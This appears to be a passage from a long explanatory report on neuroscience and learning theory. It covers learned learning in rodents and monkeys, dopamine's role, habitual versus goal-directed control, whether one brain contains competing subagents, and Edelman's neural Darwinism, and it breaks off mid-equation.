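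The researchers targeted the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal area whose neurons signal value and which exchanges connections with dopamine neurons in the midbrain. They gave neurons there a protein that inhibits the enzyme CaMKII under blue light. Synapses need CaMKII to strengthen, so the light prevents new strengthening, but it leaves existing connections intact. Five mice received the protein, and five littermates received only a fluorescent marker. For 30 sessions, the light came on for three seconds after every choice. The groups did equally badly at first, but from about the sixth session the treated mice chose the better side less often than the controls and made less use of past rewards. The researchers describe the treated mice's learning as delayed, so the block was not total.

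In another five mice, the researchers used the light only after the mice had mastered the task, and it made no detectable difference. But when the researchers silenced the orbitofrontal cortex of six expert mice before about 13% of choices, the mice almost stopped using past rewards on those trials. They fell back on a preference for one side, which drifted slowly over days, rather than choosing at random.

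Each result alone would be easy to explain in other ways, but together they exclude some possibilities:

| Where an expert mouse's trial-by-trial learning takes place | Block plasticity during training | Block plasticity in experts | Silence the area in experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| In orbitofrontal synapses | Impairs | Impairs | Impairs |
| In a region that no longer needs the orbitofrontal cortex | Impairs | No effect | No effect |
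| In orbitofrontal activity, as the theory proposes | Impairs | No effect | Impairs |
| In synapses elsewhere, with the orbitofrontal cortex passing on the result | Impairs | No effect | Impairs |
| **What happened** | **Impaired** | **No detectable effect** | **Impaired** |

The results therefore fit the theory, but they also fit the possibility that synapses outside the orbitofrontal cortex did the fast learning. Hattori and colleagues add that some kinds of plasticity that do not need CaMKII, such as brief changes in how much transmitter a synapse releases, could have continued in the orbitofrontal cortex itself.

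The researchers also trained recurrent networks on the task, changing the weights only between sessions. The networks resembled the mice only broadly. Both came to rely on past rewards and gradually settled on a stable way of using them, but only the networks learned to alternate between the spouts, which yields more water because water stays available at the neglected spout. In the networks, the more strongly activity signalled the difference in value between the two sides, the more choices depended on past rewards. The mice showed no such relationship, although two other value signals in their orbitofrontal cortex grew stronger with training.

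### Could synapses elsewhere do the fast learning?

The orbitofrontal cortex does not seem to keep the only record of recent rewards. Silencing it for most of the interval between trials should have erased a memory held only in its activity, yet on the following trials the mice were largely back to using past rewards. Something outside the area must have preserved the record. It could have been synapses, or activity in the parts of the striatum and thalamus that the theory also includes in its network.

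Better evidence for fast memory in neural activity comes from a different part of the brain. In the preprint *Emergence of rapid value inference through meta-reinforcement learning*, Lee, Hennig and colleagues (2026) trained mice on two odours. In a stable task, one odour always meant water and the other never did. In a dynamic task, the odours swapped meanings in the middle of every session. When an odour came to predict water, mice new to the task or to reversals adjusted with a time constant (the number of trials needed for nearly two-thirds of the change) of about 80 trials, compared with 2.4 for experts in the dynamic task.

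The fast memories were also short-lived. Mice in the stable task still knew which odour meant water after an eight-day break. Mice that had mastered the dynamic task had forgotten after one day, and even a five-minute pause within a session reduced their performance to chance. Long-term synaptic changes should last longer than that, whereas a pattern of activity could easily drift.

Lee and colleagues then injected a drug that blocks CaMKII into the basolateral amygdala, a region that helps animals link cues with good and bad outcomes. The drug impaired learning on the first day of the stable task, but animals already expert in the dynamic task still handled reversals normally. Silencing the amygdala while the odour was present impaired performance in both tasks, whereas silencing it just before the odour impaired only the dynamic task. This suggests that amygdala activity helps animals remember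 from one trial to the next which odour is currently good.

The researchers saw a similar shift in recurrent networks whose weights, unlike those in earlier simulations, kept changing throughout training. When they then froze the weights, the networks could no longer learn values in the stable task but could still adapt to reversals in the dynamic one. A network can therefore come to rely on its activity even when its weights can still change.

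These results strengthen the case for learned learning in general but weaken the idea that the prefrontal cortex specialises in it. They also do not rule out a narrower version of the rival explanation, because short-lived synaptic changes that do not need CaMKII could fade within minutes too, and neither team blocked those.

### When a reward is a reason to leave

The mice in these experiments learned to return promptly to whichever option had given a reward, as most reward learners eventually do. *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics* describes rats that learned to respond to reward in a different way. Four rats, each completing about 9,500 trials, foraged in a maze with three patches of two reward ports each. A port's initial chance of giving a reward was 20%, 50% or 80%. While a rat moved between the two ports of a patch, their chance of giving a reward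 fell with every visit, then recovered once the rat went to another patch.

The preprint describes the rate of depletion both as a discount "by 80%" and as a discount "by a factor of 0.8". An 80% port would fall to 16% by the next visit on the first reading and to 64% on the second. The second is almost certainly correct, because the researchers call 0.8 the true rate on a scale where 1 means no depletion. A model fitted to the rats' choices estimated how much depletion they were allowing for, and its estimate fell from about 1 towards 0.8 over several days.

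On the first day with depletion, the rats typically stayed in a patch until it stopped giving rewards. By days five to seven, they were briefly visiting a poorer patch and then returning to the best one, often even when the poorer patch had just rewarded them. They had also become more likely to leave a patch immediately after a reward, whereas a learner that simply strengthens whatever came before a reward would become less likely to do so.

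The researchers recorded 70 to 500 neurons a day in the medial prefrontal cortex and used their activity to estimate the "switch value", the value of the best alternative patch minus the value of the current one. When a rat returned to a patch it had depleted, the switch value was lower than when it had left, meaning that the patch's value had risen relative to the best alternative. Late in training this drop was much larger in three of the four rats, and it came before the rat found out whether the port would give a reward, so the activity had come to predict that the patch had refilled. On the first day, a reward on entering a patch lowered the switch value, but later the switch value rose despite the reward, as it should if the rat expects depletion.

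These rats changed what a reward led them to do, so they pass the test of changing methods when circumstances change, and do so more convincingly than an animal that only adjusts its learning rate. However, the recordings cannot show that prefrontal activity caused the new strategy, and the researchers did not examine synapses. *Dorsal prefrontal cortex drives perseverative behavior in mice* provides some causal evidence about the same region. Silencing the medial prefrontal cortex after every outcome for half a session slowed the mice's adjustment when the odds switched, while silencing a nearby motor area had at most a marginal effect.

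Harlow's monkeys worked through a long series of new problems, but the rats and mice described above did not. Samborska, Butler and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary task representations in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*, gave nine mice ten such problems. In each problem, a mouse poked its nose into a starting port and then into one of two choice ports. One choice port gave a reward more often than the other, and the odds reversed whenever the mouse was choosing the better port 75% of the time. After ten reversals, the ports moved to new positions and the next problem began.

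As the mice went from problem to problem, they adapted to reversals faster and got better at learning the sequence of pokes. On early problems they needed many reversals to stop making pokes out of order, but by the end of training they learned a new sequence within a single reversal. In trained mice, many prefrontal neurons responded to the same event, such as starting a trial, wherever the port was. Activity in the hippocampus depended more on the particular layout. This suggests that the prefrontal cortex represents what the problems have in common and the hippocampus connects it to the current situation. But the recordings began after the mice had stopped improving across problems, so they do not show how these representations developed.

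### Learning or inference?

People stay at home on Saturdays because they know what day it is, not because they relearn each week that staying at home is better than going to work. Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024), in *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, use this example to introduce another way of describing reversal tasks. An experienced animal may know that there are only two states, "left is good" and "right is good", and infer which one it is in. If the good side gives a reward 80% of the time and the other side 20%, two rewards in a row on the left raise the probability that left is good from 50% to 94%. On this reading, the animal seems to learn quickly only because it already knows the two possible states.

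Unlike a simple value learner, such an animal should also update its expectations about the option it has not just tried, as the monkeys with the left and right targets seemed to do. In *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus*, Lee and colleagues tested this in mice by presenting only one of the two odours for up to 20 trials after a reversal. When the other odour appeared, expert mice had already changed their expectations about it, but mice going through their first reversal had not. Other groups trained with odours whose values either rose and fell together or changed independently, and their inferences about the untried odour matched the pattern they had learned.

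So experienced mice do use inference, but they may still be learning. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) adopt a standard definition that an algorithm learns if its performance at a task improves with experience, and inference can meet that definition. In their example, a biologist wants to estimate the average length of a newly discovered insect species. Species averages vary around 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, and individuals vary around their species' average with a standard deviation of 2 cm. The first three specimens measure 16, 12 and 15 cm.

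Under Bayes' theorem, the estimate rises from 10 to 14.2 after the first specimen, then moves to 13.3 and 13.8 after the next two. An error-correcting rule gives the same estimates if its learning rate falls from 0.69 to 0.41 and then 0.29. The first rate is 9/(9 + 4), the variance between species divided by the total variance. Later rates are lower because the estimate has become more certain. Binz and colleagues show that a recurrent network trained on many species closely approximates these Bayesian predictions without further changes to its weights. "Inference" and "a learned learning algorithm" describe the same computation here.

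Animals can still differ in how much they have left to find out. An animal that recognises only two states can switch between them after one or two outcomes, but it can't represent a third. One that estimates each side's odds separately can handle any combination. Reversal tasks with two fixed options require little more than recognition, while new port layouts require more. A better test would give expert mice a situation they had never met, such as both spouts being good at once. If they adjusted as quickly as usual, they must have learned something more general than a choice between two known states.

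### Does dopamine do the training?

None of this establishes the theory's claim that dopamine trains the fast learner. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues studied mice that had extensive practice on a version of the two-step task. Rewards strongly influenced the mice's next choice and produced large dopamine responses. But when the researchers stimulated dopamine neurons in seven mice as the outcome arrived, the next choice did not change. The data were about 20 times more likely if stimulation had no effect than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons made no difference either. The stimulation did work, because mice tended to repeat their first choice when they were stimulated straight after making it.

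Trained mice therefore seem to use rewards as information about the state of the world, and they do not get that information from the burst of dopamine at the outcome. This supports the theory's claim that fast learning need not depend on dopamine changing synapses from trial to trial. It fits less well with the version of the model in which the prediction error replaced reward as the network's input, because a false dopamine signal should then have changed the mice's choices.

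Blanco-Pozo and colleagues propose a different model, in which a recurrent network representing the cortex learns to predict what the animal will observe next. A second network, representing the basal ganglia, uses reward prediction errors signalled by dopamine to learn which actions to take, given the cortex's activity. With all its weights frozen, the model reproduced the main features of the mice's behaviour. It is still a learned learner, but its cortical network is trained to predict accurately, not to gain reward. If the brain works like this, the prefrontal cortex may track the current situation without having acquired any goal of its own, and the pursuit of reward comes from the basal ganglia.

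To choose between the two models, researchers would have to disturb dopamine while animals are still learning how to learn. The original theory predicts that fast learning would then fail to develop. In the alternative model, the cortex should still learn to track the state of the world, even if the animal made poor use of that information.

The closest experiment so far is *Lateralized nigrostriatal dopamine pathway activation promotes early reversal learning*, in which Fleps, Yang and colleagues (2025) inhibited dopamine neurons on one side of the brain in eight mice during a reversal in a T-shaped maze. These mice did worse than nine controls in the first session, then caught up although the inhibition continued. Because the mice faced only one reversal, the experiment could not show whether dopamine helps mice get better at reversals in general. Dopamine recordings have not settled the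 matter either. In *Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning*, the mice had about ten days of preliminary training before the recordings began, which may have been enough for them to learn to use inference.

### Mice, monkeys and people

We can call a mouse a learned learner with fair confidence. Mice get faster at learning new problems of a familiar kind, and in simpler tasks they need synaptic strengthening to acquire fast learning but apparently not to use it. The main reservations are that the key groups of mice were small and that we don't know what drives the slow learning.

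The behavioural evidence from monkeys is at least as strong, because Harlow's animals eventually solved unfamiliar problems after a single guess. But the evidence that their prefrontal activity carries out this learning comes from recordings and simulations, rather than from interventions like those researchers have made in mice.

People also learn how to learn, but the evidence about how they do it is even weaker. Binz and colleagues distinguish meta-learning as a theory of how people's learning improves over time from meta-learning as a tool for building models to compare with people. Even if a trained network matches human choices very closely, people may not have acquired their way of learning as the network did, since evolution could have supplied much of it.

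## Does one brain contain several learners with different goals?

So far, this report has described a fast learner in the brain that a slower learner builds. Older evidence suggests that the brain also contains two learners side by side, which sometimes favor different actions. If they had different goals, it would be harder to treat the animal as a single agent.

### Does the rat want the food?

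A rat could learn to press a lever for food in two ways. The psychologist Edward Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and an action, so that the lever comes to trigger the press. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn what an action leads to. Drummond and Niv (2024) explain that only Tolman's view predicts that a rat will press less as soon as it stops wanting the food.

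Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested this in the early 1980s with a procedure called outcome devaluation. In a typical version, a hungry rat learns to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, the experimenters make the pellets less desirable to the rat, either by letting it eat its fill or by making it ill after eating them. Finally, they return the lever, but pressing it no longer delivers pellets. If pellets still arrived, the rat could learn directly that pressing now led to something it disliked. Without them, it has to combine two things it learned at different times, that the lever produces these pellets and that it no longer wants them.

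A rat might also press less just because it is full. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a way to rule this out. Before the test, mice spent 45 minutes drinking liquid food, in either the flavour they had been earning or a different one. Mice with limited training pressed less after drinking the earned flavour than after drinking the other.

Psychologists call behaviour that passes this test goal-directed and behaviour that fails it habitual. An animal that passes must represent the outcome and act on what it is worth to the animal now. It therefore meets the first of the four tests of agency, while the fruit fly experiments could not establish that flies do.

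Adams also found that after a lot of training, rats go on pressing the lever for food they no longer want. Damage to the dorsolateral striatum, on the upper outer side of the striatum, prevents this habit from forming, so even heavily trained rats remain goal-directed. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, part of the rat's prefrontal cortex, makes even moderately trained rats habitual. Damage to a neighbouring prefrontal area, the infralimbic cortex, returns habitual rats to goal-directed behaviour. These rats must have still known what the lever did, even while that knowledge was not controlling their behaviour.

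These lesions are the best evidence for two separate systems. The effect of training is less reliable. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that had pressed a lever for alcohol in at least 100 sessions still pressed less if they had just drunk some. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats failed the test after two or eight sessions of training and passed it after 16, the reverse of the usual order. The procedure also affects how quickly habits form. In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, rats became habitual within six sessions when the lever's appearance signalled the start of each trial.

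Habits are even harder to produce in people, at least in a laboratory. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people who had practised pressing buttons for snacks over three days kept pressing for a snack they were tired of. But in 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits by overtraining, using variants of four published tasks. These attempts may have failed because people form habits but usually correct them before acting. In 2019 Robert Hardwick and colleagues found that well-practised responses reappeared as errors when people had very little time to choose. If people do correct their habits in this way, devaluation tests that give them time to think will underestimate how much they have learned by habit.

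### Which system should decide?

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed an explanation of why the brain has both a goal-directed and a habitual system and how it chooses between them. They identified the first with model-based learning, whose calculations add errors at every step, and the second with model-free learning, whose stored values take a lot of experience to get right. In their model, each system estimates the value of an action and how uncertain that estimate is, and the system with the less uncertain estimate controls behavior.

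Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model-based system's uncertainty is 0.020 early in training and 0.002 late in training, plus 0.005 for each step it plans ahead. The model-free system's uncertainty falls from 0.040 to 0.010 over the same training. Pressing the lever is two steps from the food, and reaching into the tray is one step.

| Action | Model-based uncertainty | Model-free uncertainty | System in control |
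|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing the lever, early | 0.030 | 0.040 | Model-based |
| Pressing the lever, late | 0.012 | 0.010 | Model-free |
| Reaching into the tray, late | 0.007 | 0.010 | Model-based |

Both systems assign pressing the lever a value of 0.9. When the rat no longer wants the food, the model-based system recalculates the value as, say, 0.1, while the stored value stays at 0.9. The rat therefore presses less if the test comes early in training and carries on as before if it comes late. The model also accounts for why rats stop reaching into the tray for unwanted food even after long training, though the evidence for this finding is weaker. It also accounts for why rats remain goal-directed when they have two different actions for two different foods. Their experience is then spread over more possibilities, so the stored values stay uncertain for longer.

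There was little direct evidence that the brain compares uncertainties in this way, and the simulations were meant only to reproduce the general pattern. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates the same experiments with a different rule, in which the animal deliberates only if doing so is likely to improve its decision enough to justify the time. Both rules predict that animals shift towards habit with practice, so the effect of overtraining is not evidence for one rule over the other.

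Neither rule requires the two systems to have different goals. Daw and colleagues write that in their account both controllers pursue "identical rational ends", and they reject some economists' description of decisions as a struggle between a rational planner and an impulsive, emotional system. The stored value of pressing was accurate when the rat learned it, but it is now out of date and doesn't specify which food it was based on. A rat that presses for food it won't eat therefore shows that one of its systems is using an outdated value, not that the system has a separate goal.

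### Two systems, or one?

Many researchers doubt that the division is this clean. Daw and colleagues call strict separation a simplification, since the prefrontal cortex also receives dopamine and forms loops with the striatum. They suggest that an animal might think a few steps ahead and then use stored values for the rest, as a chess player calculates some moves and judges the resulting position by experience. In 2016 Mehdi Keramati and colleagues found that people did something like this, and planned fewer steps ahead under time pressure. On this view, habit and planning are the ends of a continuum, and most behaviour falls between them.

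Behaviour that looks like the work of two systems might also come from one. In work on the prefrontal theory, a single network that had learned only from reward behaved in a model-based way in the two-step task. But lesions can remove either kind of control and leave the other working, which would be hard to explain if the two were fully integrated. Most likely, the brain has two partly separate circuits that share information, and behaviour often reflects both. Kool et al. (2018) likewise discuss cooperation between the systems as well as competition.

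### Models with many selves

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), the computer scientist Marvin Minsky divided the mind further, proposing that intelligence comes from many simple processes, which he called agents, none of which is intelligent by itself. In his example, a child playing with blocks has one agent for building towers and another for knocking them down, and both compete with agents for eating and sleeping. The book offers a way of thinking about the mind rather than a tested model, and its agents are agents only in a weak sense.

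The psychiatrist George Ainslie divided the mind over time instead. In the formula for value used so far, each extra moment of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion. Ainslie argued that animals and people discount rewards more steeply when they are close:

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

Here $A$ is the size of the reward, $D$ the delay and $k$ a constant. With $k$ at 1 per day, a reward of 100 in three days is worth 25 now, so a person would rather have 50 immediately. Ten days earlier, the larger reward was worth 7.1 and the smaller 4.5, so the person preferred to wait for the larger one. With a constant discount factor of 0.9 per day, the larger reward would be worth about 1.5 times as much as the smaller no matter how far in advance the person compared them, and the preference would never reverse.

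Someone who expects such a reversal has a reason to prevent it. In 1974 Ainslie reported that pigeons almost always pecked a key that gave a little food at once, although they would have received more by waiting. When he gave ten of them an earlier chance to remove the tempting key, three consistently took it. Ainslie argued that people can also bind themselves without a device, by treating today's choice as a precedent. A smoker who expects one cigarette to lead to many more has more to lose by giving in. Ainslie described this as bargaining between successive selves, each in charge for a while and dependent on the others' cooperation.

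These selves share a genome and a lifetime of learning, so they differ mainly in when they make their choices. Some biologists have proposed a deeper division.

In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?*, the philosopher David Spurrett examines the idea that a person's maternal and paternal genes can have conflicting interests. Suppose Bob can help a half-sister who has the same mother but a different father. Each gene Bob inherited from his mother has a 50% chance of also being in his half-sister, so it gains if helping benefits her more than twice as much as it harms Bob. The genes from his father are not in her, so they gain nothing. Some genes behave differently depending on which parent they came from. In mice with an artificial mixture of cells, cells with only maternal genes contributed heavily to the cortex and striatum, while cells with only paternal genes contributed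 heavily to the hypothalamus, which controls basic drives.

The biologist Robert Trivers concluded that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self". Spurrett thinks this unlikely. He accepts that selection could bias some brain systems towards one set of genetic interests, but a biased system need not be a lasting agent that plans against the others.

### Why selection might favour conflict

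Selection need not remove conflict within a brain, even when the conflict looks wasteful and the genes agree. In *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, Livnat and Pippenger (2006) analysed mathematically which decision-making structures would work best for a single purpose under natural physiological limits. They proved that the best structure can include "selfish" agents in conflict with one another, even if selection acts only on the whole.

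A simplified example, not taken from the paper, helps show why limits matter. Suppose an animal can be hungry to ten different degrees and in danger to ten different degrees. A system with a separate response to every combination needs 100 settings. Two simple circuits, one that pushes the animal towards food according to its hunger and one that pushes it towards shelter according to the danger, need only 20 in total. Either circuit alone would be disastrous, and the two often push in opposite directions, but together they may be the best that a small brain can manage.

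Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, compared the two designs in a simulation. An agent moved around a grid with a different resource concentrated in each corner. It had four internal levels, such as food and water, which fell slightly with every step, and it had to keep each near 5. It could see only the squares around it and had 30,000 steps to learn.

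One version was a single network, rewarded for reducing a combined measure of how far all four levels were from their targets. The other had four networks, each rewarded based on only one level. Each of the four gave every possible move a value, and the agent usually took the move with the highest total. Each version had about 1.09 million adjustable weights.

The single learner did well only if it began with a long period of mostly random moves, whereas the modular agent matched or beat the best single learners with almost no random moves. While the agent was seeking water, for instance, its food network also learned about places the agent would not otherwise have visited. Halfway through some runs, the researchers fixed one level at 20, far above anything the networks had encountered. The modular agent kept the other three levels steady, while the single learner lost control of them and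 did not clearly recover.

The way the single learner's reward was calculated may partly explain the last result. Its combined measure was the square root of the summed fourth powers of the four distances. If three levels are 2 away from their targets and the fourth is on target, moving one of the three a step closer earns a reward of about 1.2. If the fourth level is stuck at 20, the same improvement earns only about 0.03. A single learner with a different reward might have done better.

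A later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), extended the comparison to various environments. Modular agents again explored without being made to and adapted better to change, and their advantage persisted as the number of needs increased. The paper suggests that this may be why people have long described having "multiple selves". The simulations make that plausible, but they compare only two designs and do not test how any brain is organised.

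Brains have some separate circuits for separate needs. Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, point to circuits in the hypothalamus for feeding, drinking and mating, and compare the striatum to a "parliament" that settles conflicts between goals. They argue that several goals in balance track fitness better than any one pursued to excess, as happens in addiction. This is the clearest sense in which one brain contains different goals. It differs from the division between habit and planning, since an animal can seek water out of habit or by planning.

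### When is a part of the brain an agent?

Researchers can model brain regions as players in a game without treating them as agents in the fuller sense. Alonso, Brocas and Carrillo (2013), for example, model the brain as an organisation in which a coordinator divides limited resources among systems that each have information only about their own needs. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* points out that game theory works well in fields where the players lack "agency". Such a model can therefore predict what a brain region does without showing that the region has goals.

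Having its own error signal isn't enough to make a subsystem an agent either. Each of Dulberg and colleagues' networks had its own reward and learned from its own errors, but it stored only the values of moves. It learned those values as if it would make every later choice itself, so it took no account of the other three networks. A subsystem would have a better claim to be an agent if it represented an outcome and found another way to reach it when a different subsystem got in the way. Experimenters could look for this by repeatedly blocking one circuit's influence on behaviour and testing whether the circuit learned a way round the block. Ainslie's three pigeons did forestall a competing choice, but it was one the same bird would otherwise have made a few seconds later.

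If the parts are not agents, conflict between them is no reason to deny that the organism is an agent. Plato argued that inner conflict shows that the soul has parts, using the story of Leontius, who longed to look at a pile of corpses and was disgusted with himself for it. The philosopher Luke Roelofs replies in *You are both one self and many selves* that "self" can mean either a personality that emerges from mental processes or whatever underlies those processes, so a person may have several conflicting selves in the first sense but only one in the second. Leontius could not have felt torn unless both the longing and the disgust were his.

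Conflict might still make an organism's preferences incomplete. The LessWrong forum post *why not subagents* imagines an agent that never swaps an anchovy pizza for a mushroom one, or the reverse. Two subagents that can each veto a trade could produce this behaviour, which isn't necessarily irrational. The post argues that subagents able to make every kind of trade with each other would end up with complete preferences, like a single agent. Brain circuits probably can't make such trades, so an animal may never become perfectly consistent, though few people would meet that standard.

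A part that regularly overrode the others, as a craving can in addiction, would be a more serious problem. Animals usually eat, drink and hide from danger in a workable order. In Dulberg and colleagues' simulation, no network received a reward for keeping all four levels near 5, but the four networks together kept them there. If this was a goal, it was the whole agent's goal, not any single network's.

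## Is learning inside a brain a form of natural selection?

In the conflicts described so far, the rival circuits already existed, but competition may also determine which circuits a brain ends up with. Gerald Edelman, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on antibodies, argued from 1978 that brains learn by selection. The immune system produces a huge variety of antibodies before an infection, and the cells whose antibodies fit the invader then multiply. Edelman thought that the brain likewise produces varied circuits and that experience then strengthens the useful ones. If he was right, learning might be as goalless as many people take evolution to be.

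### Edelman's theory

*Neural Darwinism* (Edelman, 1993) starts from two facts that Edelman thought ruled out comparing the brain to a computer. Brains of the same species differ in their fine wiring far more than an engineer would tolerate in a machine, and the world does not come divided into labelled objects. In his theory, the differences in wiring are the raw material from which an animal develops its own categories.

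The theory has three parts. In developmental selection, cells divide, migrate, branch and die in ways that genes only partly control, so each individual has a different "primary repertoire" of neuronal groups, each made up of hundreds to thousands of strongly connected neurons. In experiential selection, behaviour strengthens some synapses and weakens others, so groups that respond usefully become more likely to respond again. In re-entrant signalling, separate brain areas, such as those for colour and motion, exchange signals over many parallel connections, and groups that respond to the same object at the same time become linked. Edelman used this linking to explain how we see one moving red ball without a master area that combines its features.

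Some of Edelman's evidence came from the monkey cortex, where neighbouring patches respond to neighbouring patches of skin. When experimenters cut a nerve or stimulated the skin repeatedly, the borders between patches moved but stayed only one or two cells wide. Edelman argued that if neurons switched patches individually, the cells at the borders would be more mixed. This is reasonable evidence that neurons reorganise in groups, but it does not show that the process resembles natural selection.

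Selection also needs a criterion for what to keep. Edelman's group built a simulated creature, Darwin III, with one movable eye and a four-jointed arm. They gave it "values" but did not program it to track objects or reach for them. One of these values strengthened recently active synapses whenever the centre of the retina received strong stimulation. With experience, Darwin III learned to follow moving objects with its eye and reach for them with its arm. Without the values, its behaviour settled into no useful pattern. Edelman intended them to represent what evolution supplies, so they play much the same role as an evolved reward function.

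### Growing too much, then pruning

The French neuroscientist Jean-Pierre Changeux and his colleagues proposed a simpler kind of selection in 1973. In their theory of selective stabilisation, the young brain grows more connections than it needs, activity stabilises some of them, and the rest disappear. Garson (2012), in *Function, Selection, and Construction in the Brain*, quotes Changeux's summary: "To learn is to stabilize preestablished synaptic combinations, and to eliminate the surplus."

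The classic evidence comes from the visual cortex of cats, where about 80% of cells normally respond to either eye. In the 1960s Torsten Wiesel and David Hubel closed one eye of newborn kittens for the first few months of life. Afterwards, hardly any cells responded to that eye. Closing both eyes did much less damage, which suggests that connections from the open eye had displaced those from the closed eye, which had not simply withered from disuse.

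*Breeding novel solutions in the brain* describes selection among neurons and connections during development as experimentally validated, but notes that the original theories included only one round of variation and selection, even if that round took years. Later research found repeated rounds of growth and loss, and adult brains continue to add and remove synapses over hours or days.

### Crick's objection

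Francis Crick reviewed Edelman's 1987 book on the theory in "Neural Edelmanism". *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands, 2012) describes the dispute. Crick agreed that experience could select among synapses by changing their strength, but objected that this "would describe almost all theories of neural nets". He could find no worthwhile analogy between natural selection and the developing brain. The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod replied that the analogy was close. He argued that differences in how well neuronal groups respond change how likely they are to respond in future, much as differences in adaptation change how common a genotype is.

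Fernando and colleagues think the two sides meant different things by "selection". In the broad sense, which the theorist George Price made precise, selection occurs whenever the amounts of different things change in a way that depends on their properties. Price remarked that his equation applied equally well to choosing a radio station by turning a dial. The biologist John Maynard Smith set stricter conditions for evolution by natural selection. The units must multiply, offspring must resemble their parents, and some inherited differences must affect survival or reproduction. Fires do not evolve in this sense because, although they multiply, a new fire does not inherit the character of the fire that lit it.

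| Process | Variation | Differential success | Heredity through copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Genetic differences | Some variants leave more offspring | Yes |
| Changeux's pruning | Surplus synapses | Some synapses survive | No |
| Edelman's experiential selection | Differently wired groups | Some groups become stronger | No |

Edelman accepted the difference, writing that experiential selection works by "differential amplification" instead of differential reproduction. Strengthening a synapse does not copy it, and a synapse that survives pruning leaves no offspring. Neither theory, therefore, describes natural selection under the strict definition.

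Garson's account of selection answers Crick's other complaint, that "selection" could describe almost any change in a brain. Garson contrasts selection with construction, in which activity creates or strengthens a connection where it is needed. If two neurons often fire together and a new synapse grows between them, this is construction, because the synapse wasn't chosen from a surplus. For Garson, selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but this isn't selection in his sense because no rock's survival depends on the others. The connections from a kitten's two eyes do affect each other's chances, so they qualify as such a population.

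### What copying would add

The lack of copying matters because copying lets a good solution spread and improve. Fernando and colleagues imagine robots searching a mountain range for its highest peak. If each robot searches alone, one that gets stuck on a low hill is wasted. If robots can call others to join them, the group can move to the best place found so far and continue searching from there.

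Fernando and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated robot that had to approach a white triangle and ignore a rectangle under changing light. An algorithm that copied and mutated the better control networks reached the maximum score of 1.00 in all 85 runs. The same algorithm without copying averaged 0.38, although it still gave more trials to the better candidates. Both methods had the same total of 8 million tests. Copying helps less when good solutions are easy to reach step by step. Fernando and colleagues do not claim that real neural networks develop in this way.

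Some researchers propose that brains contain replicators, meaning patterns that get copied with occasional changes. In one scheme, each neuron in layer A has a fixed connection to a partner in layer B. Suppose neuron A1 excites A2. Whenever A1 fires, A2 fires just afterwards, and their partners B1 and B2 fire in the same order. Synapses within layer B start out weak but strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one. The connection from B1 to B2 therefore grows, and layer B has copied a piece of layer A's wiring. Different wirings can produce the same firing pattern, so the early models needed extra neurons to correct copying errors. With this error correction, the researchers could evolve networks of 20 to 30 neurons towards a chosen pattern of connections.

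Other models copy activity instead of wiring, for instance by using neurons with two stable states to reproduce one region's pattern of "on" and "off" in another region. *Evolvable Neuronal Paths* treats the route that activity takes through a network as what varies and multiplies, and argues that natural selection can work without copying from a template.

There is little evidence that real brains do any of this. Fernando and colleagues cite research in which one neuron acquired another's response characteristics, and work on cultured neurons whose activity came to reflect the stimulation they had received. These findings show that activity can shape connections, but not that brains copy whole circuits, let alone that successive copies inherit variations and the better ones spread. Fernando and colleagues acknowledged that no one knew whether such replicators exist. A few years later, *Neuronal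 boost to evolutionary dynamics* reported that no experiment had yet verified their existence.

In *From Bayes to Darwin*, Csillag, Giaffar and colleagues (2025) simulate how neural representations could begin to evolve in a system that selection had first shaped to estimate probabilities. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, are sympathetic to the idea of evolution within the brain but call the proposed mechanisms hypothetical. Brains do select among connections, at least during development, but the idea that anything inside them evolves in Maynard Smith's sense remains speculative.

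### The same equation

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection more closely in its mathematics than in its mechanism. Biologists describe how selection changes the make-up of a population with the replicator equation:

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\,(f_i - \bar f)$$

Here $x_i$ is type $i$'s share of the population, $f_i$ is its fitness, and $\bar f$ is the average fitness. Types with above-average fitness become more common.

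In a simple reinforcement rule called cross learning, a learner that chooses action $a$ and receives a reward $u$ between 0 and 1 changes its probabilities as follows:

$$p_a \leftarrow p_a + \alpha u (1 - p_a), \qquad p_b \leftarrow p_b - \alpha u\, p_b \ \text{ for every other action } b$$

Suppose a bird is equally likely to visit field A, which always gives a reward of 0.8, or field B, which always gives 0.4. If the learning rate α is 0.1, visiting A raises the bird's probability of choosing A next time from 0.5 to 0.54, and visiting B lowers it from 0.5 to 0.48. The average change is therefore +0.01.

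Now suppose that half of a population has a fitness of 0.8 and the other half 0.4, for an average of 0.6. The replicator equation says that the fitter type's share grows at a rate of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1 per unit of time, or 0.01 over a tenth of a unit. This matches the bird's average change, with the learning rate acting as the length of the time step. For any number of actions, the expected change is

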